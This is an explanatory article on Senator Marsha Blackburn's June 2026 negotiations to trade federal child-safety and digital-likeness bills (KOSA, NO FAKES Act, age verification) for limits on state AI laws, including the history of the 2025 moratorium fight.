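# Marsha Blackburn and the June 2026 talks on trading child safety laws for limits on state AI laws

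## What were the June 2026 talks about, and who is Marsha Blackburn?

In June 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led talks with the White House on a package of federal technology laws. She wanted Congress to pass bills that would protect children online and give people rights over computer-generated imitations of their voices and faces. In exchange, the White House wanted the package to stop states from making some laws on artificial intelligence (AI).

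The first public account of the talks, Axios' *Scoop* of 8 June, relied heavily on a Blackburn spokesperson, who said the senator was "spearheading" the negotiation and that the two sides were still finishing the text. The spokesperson named three parts: the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make online platforms responsible for preventing certain harms to minors; the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital imitations of real people; and age verification requirements. Nine days later Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, named the App Store Accountability Act, an age verification bill, as part of the package and wrote of Blackburn's "deal" with the White House. The administration disclosed much less, telling Axios only that it was engaging "across government and industry". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view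 from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that it refused to say whether it supported any of the individual bills. Most of what the public knew about the terms in June therefore came from Blackburn's side.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The US Constitution puts valid federal law above state law, so state laws that conflict with federal law cannot be enforced. Congress can also pass a statute that bars states from legislating on a subject at all, even if their laws would not otherwise conflict with federal law.

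The federal minimum wage is a familiar example of a floor. States may require employers to pay more, and many do. In the couple of states that set a lower minimum, the federal rate still applies to most jobs. If Congress forbade states to require more than the federal rate, that rate would also become a ceiling. Workers in states with a higher minimum would lose it, and nothing would change for workers elsewhere.

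Most of the argument over AI preemption is about ceilings, and whether a ceiling is good or bad depends on the federal rule that comes with it. A strict national rule could give new protection to people in a state that has no law of its own, but take some away in a state that had gone further. If Congress blocks state laws and puts little or nothing in their place, nobody gains any protection. That was the main complaint about the 2025 moratorium, which Blackburn helped to defeat and which would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years.

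The package Blackburn described in June would limit state AI laws subject by subject. According to MLex (2026), she said on 17 June that states could keep regulating AI in many areas but not in children's online safety, intellectual property protection for content creators, the protection of communities from high electricity rates and job loss, or censorship and bias in the training of AI systems. This is subject-matter preemption, which fits the spokesperson's assurance to Axios that the package was not "blanket" preemption of all AI or child safety laws. Within each listed subject, though, states could lose nearly all their power to regulate AI, depending on text that nobody had yet published.

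### Why the states were writing the rules

Congress had passed no general law on AI by June 2026, but the states had passed many AI laws. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState.ai, counted 634 state AI bills and 99 new laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. For 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures, quoted in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*, found about 100 measures in 38 states, while the Center on Technology Policy at New York University found 159 laws in 46 states. The trackers presumably differ on what counts as an AI law, so each one's figures are best compared only with its own.

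*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), which continues the New York University count, counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July, slightly fewer than the 121 a year earlier. The new laws focused more on issues that worry voters of both parties. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots, programs built to act as a friend or partner. Most of these require a warning that the chatbot is not human, along with measures against sexual content involving minors and against self-harm. At least six laws restricted health insurers' use of AI. Broader efforts were scaled back, with Colorado heavily cutting its sweeping 2024 law against discrimination by algorithms.

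A smaller group of laws covered the companies building the most powerful models. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, requiring developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess the most severe risks and report serious incidents to regulators. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill that would also require a yearly outside audit. The bill drew nearly unanimous support, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and in mid-June it was waiting for the governor's signature.

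Of the fourteen states that Brennen counts as having passed chatbot laws in 2026, eight had a Republican governor and Republican majorities in the legislature. A federal ban on state AI laws would therefore have undone some of the recent work of Republican legislators, often on child safety, which helps to explain why preemption kept meeting resistance within the president's own party. Blackburn's view, according to *Data Privacy* from her Senate office, is that states stepped in only because Washington had not acted. If that is right, a federal law would remove the reason for the state ones, which fits the trade discussed in the talks.

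### Why the companies and the White House wanted one rule

The usual argument against state AI laws is that they form a patchwork. A chatbot is available in all fifty states, so its developer can build different versions for different states or build one that satisfies the strictest, in which case one legislature in effect sets the rule for the country. Either way, the developer has to keep track of fifty sets of requirements, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. President Trump made this case in a December 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" that make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", in a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National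 Markets*.

Trump also cited competition with China, writing in a post quoted by ASIS International that without "one Federal Standard" China would easily catch up. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was still making this argument on the day the June talks became public. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported his warning that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead of six to nine months.

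AI companies spent money to influence the outcome. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a pro-preemption super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The Associated Press reported that critics in both parties, along with civil liberties and consumer groups, worried that a ban on state rules would be a favor to large companies that already face little oversight. Following fifty sets of state rules does cost companies money, but those that want a single national standard may also want it to be weak.

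Trump could not repeal state AI laws on his own by executive order, so his December order pressured states instead. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the objectionable ones, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that had them. Six months later, the Associated Press found no indication that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld any funds. The threat may still have had some effect. By Brennen's count, 29 states had passed AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. But ten of the states that had not passed one in 2026 still had legislatures in session, and Brennen found no clear pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at stake.

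In March 2026 the White House published a framework of legislative recommendations on AI. The administration asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when someone else uses their product to break the law, according to a same-day summary, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026). States would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers and preventing fraud.

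### Why a Republican bill needed Democrats

Most bills need only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but senators can hold up the vote by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. Republicans had 53 seats, so even if they all agreed, an AI bill needed at least seven votes from outside the party.

Budget reconciliation is a way around the threshold that lets a simple majority pass measures dealing with taxes and spending. Republicans tried to pass the moratorium that way in 2025. A package that set rules for app stores and social media platforms was unlikely to qualify, so its supporters would have to win over Democrats. Kim and O'Brien called that "a heavy lift".

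This arithmetic largely explains the trade. Few Democrats supported preemption on its own, while KOSA had passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in the previous Congress. Attaching preemption to KOSA might win some of those votes, but nobody knew how many, since senators who had voted for KOSA alone had not committed to a version that also limited their home states' AI laws. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that Congress should do something on AI but saw little room in the calendar. Zweifel-Keegan suspected that Schumer would rather wait until after the November elections, when Democrats expected to be stronger.

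Republican votes were not certain either. Blackburn had not previously supported the White House on preemption, and Axios judged that her support would be key to passing anything.

### Blackburn and the other people involved

Blackburn, born in 1952, ran Tennessee's state commission for film, entertainment and music in the mid-1990s. She later served four years in the Tennessee Senate and sixteen in the US House of Representatives, and has been a US senator since January 2019. In June 2026 she was also running for governor of Tennessee. She won in November and will have to resign from the Senate to take office, the Associated Press reported in *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026).

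Blackburn had a formal role in the subjects of the talks because she sat on both Senate committees that would debate the child safety and likeness bills. KOSA falls under the Commerce Committee, where she chaired the subcommittee on consumer protection, technology and data privacy. The NO FAKES Act falls under the Judiciary Committee. That committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress* lists her as chair of the subcommittee on privacy and technology and a member of the one on intellectual property.

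Blackburn also has a local reason to care about voices and likenesses, because Nashville is a center of the recording industry. A state official quoted in the Tennessee Department of Economic and Community Development's *State Announces Launch of West Tennessee Music Census* (2026) said music and entertainment provide more than 60,000 jobs and contribute over $6 billion a year to the state's economy. The official was promoting a home industry, but even much lower figures would give a Tennessee senator reason to care about software that can imitate a singer.

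Five other people recur in the story:

- Ted Cruz, Republican of Texas, chaired the full Commerce Committee, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress* records. Cruz supported KOSA, but relations with Blackburn had been cold since the fight over the moratorium, in Zweifel-Keegan's account.
- John Thune, Republican of South Dakota, was the Senate majority leader and largely decided which bills reached the floor. Thune had warned that many senators worried about "trampling" on states' rights.
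- Brett Guthrie, Republican of Kentucky, chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had produced its own child safety package with a weaker version of KOSA. Guthrie also wanted AI preemption.
- Michael Kratsios directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and took part in meetings that the White House held in June with child safety and conservative groups.
- David Sacks was the White House "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that Sacks would go on to chair the president's council of science advisers jointly with Kratsios, so by June Sacks was still advising the president but no longer held the AI post.

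## Which bills did Blackburn want passed, and what would they do?

In exchange for limits on state AI laws, Blackburn wanted KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and some form of age verification. She wrote KOSA with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and was a lead sponsor of the NO FAKES Act. Both bills had wide support in both parties, but after several years of attempts, neither had become law by June 2026. Other Republicans proposed two related child safety bills, one on app stores and one on chatbots.

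### Whom KOSA covers and what it requires

KOSA deals mainly with how companies design online services, and much less with what people post on them. The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), the version Blackburn introduced in May 2025, applies to social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors (anyone under 17) use or are reasonably likely to use. It exempts email, internet providers, schools, libraries, nonprofit organizations, business software, and most news and sports sites. A stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT does not obviously fit any of the four categories, so the bill would probably have had little direct effect on chatbots, even though it was the main child safety bill in a trade over AI law.

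The central provision is the duty of care. A company would have to "exercise reasonable care" in creating and using any design feature, in order to prevent and mitigate seven groups of harms to minors:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior
- depression and anxiety, if the symptoms are clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use of the service
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use
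- physical violence, or online harassment serious enough to affect a major part of a minor's life
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

A design feature is anything that encourages minors to visit more often, stay longer or do more on the service. Examples in the text include endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, rewards for time spent, in-game purchases and filters that alter a person's appearance. The duty applies only where a reasonable person would agree that the company could have foreseen the harm and that the feature contributed to it, so a company would not be liable just because a teenager with an eating disorder used its app.

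KOSA would also require specific safeguards when a company knows that a user is a minor or when the circumstances make it fairly clear. Minors would be able to limit who can contact them, hide their personal data, restrict the sharing of their location and opt out of personalized recommendations. Each setting would start at the most protective level the company offers and stay there unless a parent changed it. Parents would get tools to view account settings, restrict purchases and limit time on the service. These tools would be on by default for children under 13. Companies would have 10 days to respond to a report of harm to a minor, or 21 days if they have fewer than 10 million monthly users in the United States. They would have to respond faster in an emergency. They would not have to verify anyone's age.

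A shorter part of the bill also covers adults. Platforms would have to tell users when an algorithm selects posts using personal data they did not knowingly provide for that purpose, and let them switch to an algorithm that doesn't use such data.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, would enforce all of this. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards and over the bill's disclosure and transparency rules, but not over the duty of care. The bill would not give parents a new right to sue.

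### Endless scroll on a teenager's account

Suppose a 15-year-old scrolls through a video app from ten in the evening until two in the morning most nights. The app is a covered platform because teenagers use it, and endless scrolling is the first example in the bill's list of design features. The bill defines compulsive use as persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects a major life activity, and it names sleep as one such activity.

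To bring a case under the duty of care, the FTC would have to show that the company could reasonably have foreseen this pattern and that endless scrolling contributed to it. Internal research linking the feature to lost sleep would make foreseeability fairly easy to show. The two sides would then argue over whether the company had taken reasonable care. KOSA does not prescribe a remedy, so the company might pause the feed after an hour, turn off autoplay at night, or try something else. It could defend its choice by showing that it had good reason to expect the measure to work, and would not have to guarantee that the teenager slept more.

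The safeguards would apply without proof of harm. If the teenager entered a true date of birth at sign-up, the company would have to limit endless scrolling on the account from the first day, and a state attorney general could sue if it did not. If the teenager claimed to be 22, the safeguards would apply only if something else revealed their real age, such as frequent posts about ninth grade. The duty of care has an advantage here because it covers harm to minors generally and does not depend on the company knowing a particular user's age.

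The bill would not require companies to stop minors like this teenager from deliberately searching for content. But it would cover a feed that keeps offering extreme dieting videos to someone who watched one, because it counts personalized recommendation systems as a design feature. Much of the dispute over free speech concerns cases like this.

### KOSA's progress from 2022 to June 2026

Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced KOSA on 16 February 2022, after five subcommittee hearings about social media companies and children. The first version already included protective default settings, a duty to prevent harms and a yearly independent audit, according to Senator Blackburn's office in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Introduce Comprehensive Kids' Online Safety Legislation* (2022). In *Growing Momentum For The Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), her office announced that the bill had 64 Senate cosponsors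 and that the sponsors had revised the text. One revision allowed only the FTC to enforce the duty of care. LGBT groups had feared that conservative state attorneys general would use the duty against material about gender and sexuality.

On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed KOSA, together with an update to the federal children's privacy law, by 91 votes to 3. Axios (2024) called it the most substantial technology regulation to pass the Senate in years. The three opponents were Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, and the Republicans Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah.

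The House never voted on it. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, had concerns about the duty of care, and some progressives were wary of the whole bill. In December 2024 the sponsors tried to rescue it with a new text they had negotiated with X, Elon Musk's social media company. House Speaker Mike Johnson still did not bring it to the floor. He told reporters he cared about protecting children online but worried about the effect on free speech, according to The Journal's *Despite strong bipartisan support, bill to protect kids online fails to advance*. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

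Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA in May 2025, this time with the Senate leaders of both parties, Thune and Schumer, as cosponsors from the first day. The following spring, juries in California and New Mexico found against social media companies in cases about harm to young people. Blackburn chaired a hearing on the verdicts on 13 May 2026, and her office used the occasion to announce OpenAI's support for the bill in *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Her office also reported that Ted Cruz had promised at a rally the day before to move KOSA out of the Commerce Committee and help get it signed by the end of the year.

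Blumenthal said in the same announcement that the only people still opposed were increasingly "Mark Zuckerberg and his lobbyists". His remark leaves out the civil liberties groups, which had never dropped their objections. OpenAI probably gave up little by endorsing the bill, because its main product is a poor fit for the bill's definition of a covered platform.

By the end of June, KOSA had about 75 Senate cosponsors. Blackburn's office gave that number on 29 June, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had said 76 three days earlier. Either figure is well above the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, so KOSA did not need AI preemption to attract votes in the Senate. It still needed time on the Senate floor and the House's agreement to the duty of care.

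### How the House version differs

The House had its own KOSA by then, as one part of the KIDS Act, a package of child safety bills that it passed on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of Congress, compares the House version with the Senate bill. These are the main differences:

| | Senate version | House version |
|---|---|---|
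| Main obligation | Take reasonable care in designing features | Have reasonable policies, practices and procedures |
| Mental health harms | Eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression, anxiety, compulsive use | None of these |
| Services covered | Social media, online games, messaging, video streaming | Mainly social media |
| Direct messages | No specific rules | Parents hear about new contacts and can disable messaging for children under 13 |
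| Deadline for answering reports | 10 days, or 21 for smaller platforms | 10 days for all |

Both versions would require companies to address sexual exploitation, drug sales, financial deception and some forms of violence. The House text is stricter than the Senate one in places, particularly on direct messages, through which many predators reach children. State attorneys general could also enforce all of it.

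The missing duty of care matters most for cases like the 15-year-old's. The House version would still require companies to let minors limit features that encourage compulsive use. But compulsive use is not among the harms their policies would have to address, and the FTC could not argue that a company should have foreseen the damage and built the product differently. A company could meet the main obligation with decent procedures for removing drug dealers and predators, and leave the feed largely unchanged.

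In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, the two senators called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability." Cantwell objected that it left out online games, which many children find hard to stop playing, and that "reasonable policies" was too vague to work as a standard. She spoke at an event with parents whose children had died after being harmed through social media, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Presser on Kids Online Safety* (2026). One of them, Kristin Bride, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after classmates bullied him through an anonymous messaging app, said that a bill without the duty of care was worse than no bill. Tricia Maciejewski, whose 13-year-old son died after a predator extorted him on Instagram, said such a bill would lead parents to trust that their children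 were safer when they were not.

The two Democratic senators blamed the changes on pressure from technology companies, as Casper (2026) reported in *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act*. Companies had an interest in a weaker duty. But Johnson said he held back the 2024 bill because of free speech concerns, and those concerns alone could have led a House majority to drop the duty of care.

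### Would KOSA lead companies to censor?

Some civil liberties groups argue that the duty of care would violate the First Amendment. Several of the listed harms depend partly on what people read and watch. If a company risks a federal lawsuit for recommending the wrong video to a teenager but risks nothing for hiding a harmless one, it will tend to hide too much. An automated filter might hide a video about recovering from anorexia, for example, because it resembles one that encourages anorexia. And because the FTC would choose which cases to bring, the subjects companies consider risky could change with each administration.

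Opponents on the left and the right have worried about how different governments might use KOSA. Wyden acknowledged in 2024 that revisions had made it less likely that "MAGA extremists" could use the bill against lawful information for teenagers, but he thought the changes did not go far enough, according to the Washington Examiner's *Children online safety bills breeze through Senate in rare bipartisan win*. He also feared lawsuits against services that offer encryption or anonymity, which some children use to protect themselves. Rand Paul, on the right, also worried about free speech.

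The sponsors reply that KOSA regulates products, not speech. They can point to provisions that protect deliberate searches and forbid the government to enforce the duty of care based on users' viewpoints. After the negotiation with X, they said in *Blackburn, Blumenthal Statement on New 'X' Negotiated KOSA Text* (2024), from Senator Blackburn's office, that the new wording should end the "false narrative" that officials would use the bill to censor Americans.

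This is a good answer for endless scrolling, which keeps people on an app whatever the videos show. It is weaker for recommendations, where the harm often comes from the content the system picks. The viewpoint provision would stop the FTC from punishing a company for carrying one side of an argument, but it would not stop a cautious company from removing both sides. It is hard to predict how much companies would remove, and that would depend a lot on what the FTC and the courts treat as reasonable care. Axios expected lawsuits to delay the bill's effects for a long time.

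### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The NO FAKES Act would give every person a federal right to decide who may use digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a new, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. It must put the person in a performance or appearance that never happened, or materially alter one that did. Authorized remixes and samples are excluded.

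While alive, a person could license this right but not sell it. A license could last up to ten years for an adult and five for a minor. A minor's license would also need a court's approval and would end at 18. After the person's death, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years, and the heirs could keep renewing it for as long as they used it publicly, up to 70 years after the death.

The bill would prohibit making an unauthorized replica available to the public. It would also prohibit distributing a product whose main purpose is to copy specific people without permission, or marketing a product for that purpose. It would not cover private copying, so a teenager who cloned a singer's voice and kept the recording at home would not be liable. The developer of a general-purpose voice generator would not be liable either, unless the developer designed or promoted it for copying particular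 people. In most cases, a defendant would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. Labeling a replica "made with AI" would not be a defense.

A singer who finds a fake song on a video site would send the site's designated agent a notice that identifies the recording and states in good faith that it is unauthorized. The site would then have to take the song down as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. Sites built around users' uploads would also have to use a digital fingerprint, a code that identifies matching copies of a file, to remove any copies uploaded after the site has processed the notice. A site that did all this would not be liable for the song.

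The person who uploaded the song could send a counter-notice saying the song was authorized, was not a replica or fell under an exception. The site could then restore the song after at least 14 days, unless the singer sued first. Either side would owe at least $25,000 for each knowingly false statement.

A successful plaintiff could recover actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum if that was larger. An individual would owe $5,000 for each fake work. A platform that had tried in good faith to follow the rules would owe $25,000. The $750,000 maximum that supporters and critics tend to quote applies only to platforms that had made no such effort. They would owe $5,000 for every copy, display or transmission of the work, so they would reach the maximum after 150 plays of one song. Courts could add punitive damages for willful violations.

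The bill as introduced has exceptions for news, public affairs and sports coverage, for commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and for replicas that appear only fleetingly. Documentaries and biographical films could also use replicas, with some fictionalization, provided they did not give the false impression that the person had taken part. None of these exceptions would cover sexually explicit replicas. Libraries, archives and nonprofit educational institutions have separate exemptions.

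### From the ELVIS Act to the June committee vote

Tennessee already had a similar law. In March 2024 Governor Bill Lee signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which added voices to an older state law protecting names, photographs and likenesses. Like the federal bill, it covers people who share unauthorized imitations as well as companies that sell tools made mainly to produce them. The head of the Nashville Songwriters Association International said that the NO FAKES Act "emulates" the Tennessee law and would extend it to the whole country. Donaldson (2026) noted in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the federal bill would leave the ELVIS Act in force, even though it would override many later state laws on digital replicas. That made its preemption easy for a Tennessee senator to support.

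Blackburn, her fellow Republican Thom Tillis, and the Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar circulated a draft of the NO FAKES Act in 2023 and introduced versions of it in 2024 and 2025. They introduced the third version in the Senate on 20 May 2026. It added the counter-notice, the exemptions for libraries and researchers, and technical changes for music streaming services, according to Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026).

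The list of supporters was unusual for a bill that would create new liability. It included the three major record groups, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Disney and the Motion Picture Association, along with YouTube, TikTok, IBM and OpenAI. The technology companies had reasons to like the bill, because platforms would know what they had to do to avoid liability and makers of general-purpose AI tools would usually not be liable for their customers' fakes. Spotify was more guarded and said there was still work to do.

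Mitch Glazier, the RIAA's chief executive, said the White House framework had recommended the NO FAKES Act. If he was right, that bill was probably the one on Blackburn's list that the White House found easiest to accept.

On 18 June 2026, in the middle of the talks, the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill. It had made small changes, such as protecting people whose creations resemble an unknown person by coincidence. Despite the unanimous vote, Donaldson reported that some senators doubted whether the bill protected legitimate speech and had agreed to keep working on it with the sponsors. Coons called for a quick vote in the full Senate in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office. The House Judiciary Committee had not yet taken up its version.

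Those doubts concern the takedown process more than the right itself. A platform that receives a notice risks paying damages if it leaves the video up and loses nothing by removing it, so it will usually remove it. A court might decide only much later whether the video was a parody. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains that open internet groups criticized earlier drafts for giving the person who posted the material no formal way to object. The sponsors responded with the counter-notice, the exceptions and the penalties for false claims. Coons said they had strengthened the bill without compromising free speech.

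The counter-notice helps, but filing one would be much harder than filing a complaint. A person can sign a complaint electronically, but anyone who objects to it must physically sign the counter-notice in front of a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Even then, the platform may choose not to restore the material, and it would have to wait 14 days to do so without risking its protection. Somebody who posted a satirical video of a candidate two weeks before an election could win the dispute but not have the video restored until the election was over.

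### Age checks in app stores and limits on chatbots

The App Store Accountability Act would move age checks to app stores. Mike Lee introduced it in the Senate in 2025, and John James, a Michigan Republican, sponsored it in the House. Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores in the United States, would have to verify each account holder's age group, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the minor downloaded an app or bought anything in one. They would also pass the age group on to the app's developer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supports this approach and argues that parents would rather deal with one check than a separate one in every app. The bill would also shift much of the work and legal risk of checking ages from Meta to Apple and Google. Apple and Google object that they would have to collect sensitive information from everybody,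 including adults who only want a weather app, and share it with developers who don't need it. Google has accused Meta of trying to offload its own responsibilities. Each company's position suits its business, but the bill would indeed reduce privacy and be more convenient for parents. It would also strengthen KOSA, whose safeguards apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, because a company that had received an age signal from the app store would find it hard to deny knowing.

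The GUARD Act, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, covers the chatbots that KOSA mostly leaves out. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026, by 22 votes to 0 according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Blackburn's spokesperson did not name the bill as part of the June package, but the package's age verification requirements could have drawn on it. The GUARD Act would make every chatbot verify its users' ages, so adults would have to prove their age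 too. Civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad, The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Companion chatbots can be hard to tell apart from ordinary assistants, since both may chat about a bad day at school. A company worried about criminal penalties might therefore keep minors off both.

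## Why did Blackburn help defeat the 2025 ban on state AI laws?

Blackburn said she opposed the moratorium because it would have stopped states from protecting children and artists before Congress had passed any protections. She fought it for most of June 2025, agreed to a weaker version on 29 June, and withdrew her support a day later. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

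### From the House bill to Cruz's version

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. In May 2025 Brett Guthrie's committee added one to the tax and spending bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing the laws during a 26-hour session, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025), and the full House passed the bill later that month. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on 3 June that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. Guthrie later admitted that he should have done more to persuade fellow Republicans to support the moratorium.

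The sponsors put the ban in a budget bill because Republicans could pass it through reconciliation without Democratic votes. But a reconciliation bill has to follow the Byrd rule, which keeps out policy changes that have little to do with taxes or spending. A plain ban on state AI laws neither raises nor spends federal money, so it would probably have broken that rule.

Cruz got around this by turning the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. At first, states that regulated AI would have lost access to a $42 billion broadband fund, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Cruz then narrowed the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, so a state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up its share. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed this version to stay in the bill.

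Maria Cantwell argued that the wording still put the $42 billion in broadband money at risk, which Cruz denied. The dispute mattered because $500 million divided evenly among fifty states is only $10 million each. Most states with AI laws they cared about could have turned that down, but few could have given up their broadband money.

### Who opposed it in June

By 12 June, Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had publicly opposed the moratorium. On 18 June, Blackburn held a press briefing with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington state, one from each party. A week later, she sent Thune, the majority leader, a letter setting out her objections. Hawley and Paul also signed it, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

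On 26 June 2025, Cruz said that the moratorium would not affect copyright laws such as Tennessee's, Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) reported. But the next day, Blackburn's spokesperson said that the senator had tried repeatedly to work with Cruz, "to no avail", and would offer an amendment to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Blackburn to offer amendment to strip AI pause from budget bill* (2025).

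Seventeen Republican governors asked for the same thing that day. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led their letter, and Bill Lee of Tennessee, who had signed the ELVIS Act into law, joined it. The governors praised the rest of the bill but warned that the ban would "undo all the work states have done" to protect people from misuse of AI. Blackburn therefore had her own governor's support in defending the ELVIS Act, and had little to fear at home from opposing Cruz.

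### The compromise of 29 June

Two days later, on a Sunday, Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz and dropped her plan to remove the provision. Under their amendment, printed in full in the Congressional Record, a state that accepted money from the $500 million fund could not enforce laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI for five years, down from ten. Several kinds of state law could remain in force, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

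Blackburn said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", Axios (2025) reported. According to Politico, as cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she agreed to the deal partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance KOSA, which had to get through his committee. If so, she was already linking limits on state AI laws to progress on KOSA a year before the White House talks.

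The amendment left the argument about broadband money unresolved. It let the federal official in charge of the program take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that had accepted some of the new money and then broken the pause. The clause did not limit the penalty to the new money, so Cantwell's fear was reasonable given the text, though a state could still have avoided the risk by taking nothing from the new fund.

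### How one phrase could have undone the exemptions

The amendment exempted child safety and likeness laws as examples of "generally applicable" laws, which states could keep enforcing on the condition that they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Blackburn needed this condition to have little effect, because the laws she most wanted to protect deal largely with harms that AI causes.

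That same Sunday night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) published *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. They noted that a comma separates the phrase from the list before it, so a court would probably apply the condition to every kind of law on the list, not just to the last item, the common law that judges develop. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely lose their protection.

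The ELVIS Act shows the problem. If Tennessee had accepted the federal money and then tried to enforce the act against a company selling voice-cloning software, the company could have sued to stop the state, arguing that the act falls almost entirely on AI companies and so burdens AI disproportionately. Tennessee could have replied that the act belongs to an older, general law on names and likenesses, and that preventing voice theft is a good reason for the burden. That might have persuaded a judge that the burden was not "undue". But the amendment's wording was "undue *or* disproportionate", so the company could still have won by showing that the law affected AI much more than other technology.

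A law written in response to a new technology will usually fail a test like this. Laws against AI voice clones, for example, rarely place the same burden on tape recorders.

The compromise may have protected some laws less well than Cruz's earlier version. As Arnold and Bullock noted, that version exempted generally applicable laws regardless of how heavily they burdened AI, so the compromise's new test of that burden could have removed protection from some laws on facial recognition or personal data. Supporters saw the change as a clarification. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the amendment only named a few kinds of general law that would be exempt. On that reading, Blackburn had gained a pause five years shorter and some helpful examples of exempt laws, but little new protection for the laws on her list.

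### The deal collapses on 30 June

By Monday morning, advocacy groups were circulating the legal analysis in the Senate. The Coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) wrote to Senate leaders that the revised exemptions would fail, citing the ELVIS Act as an example. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, signed the letter, as did the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, parents' groups and several musicians' organizations. The coalition said states would have to prove that their laws did not overburden AI. The amendment did not assign the burden of proof, but states would have faced lawsuits either way.

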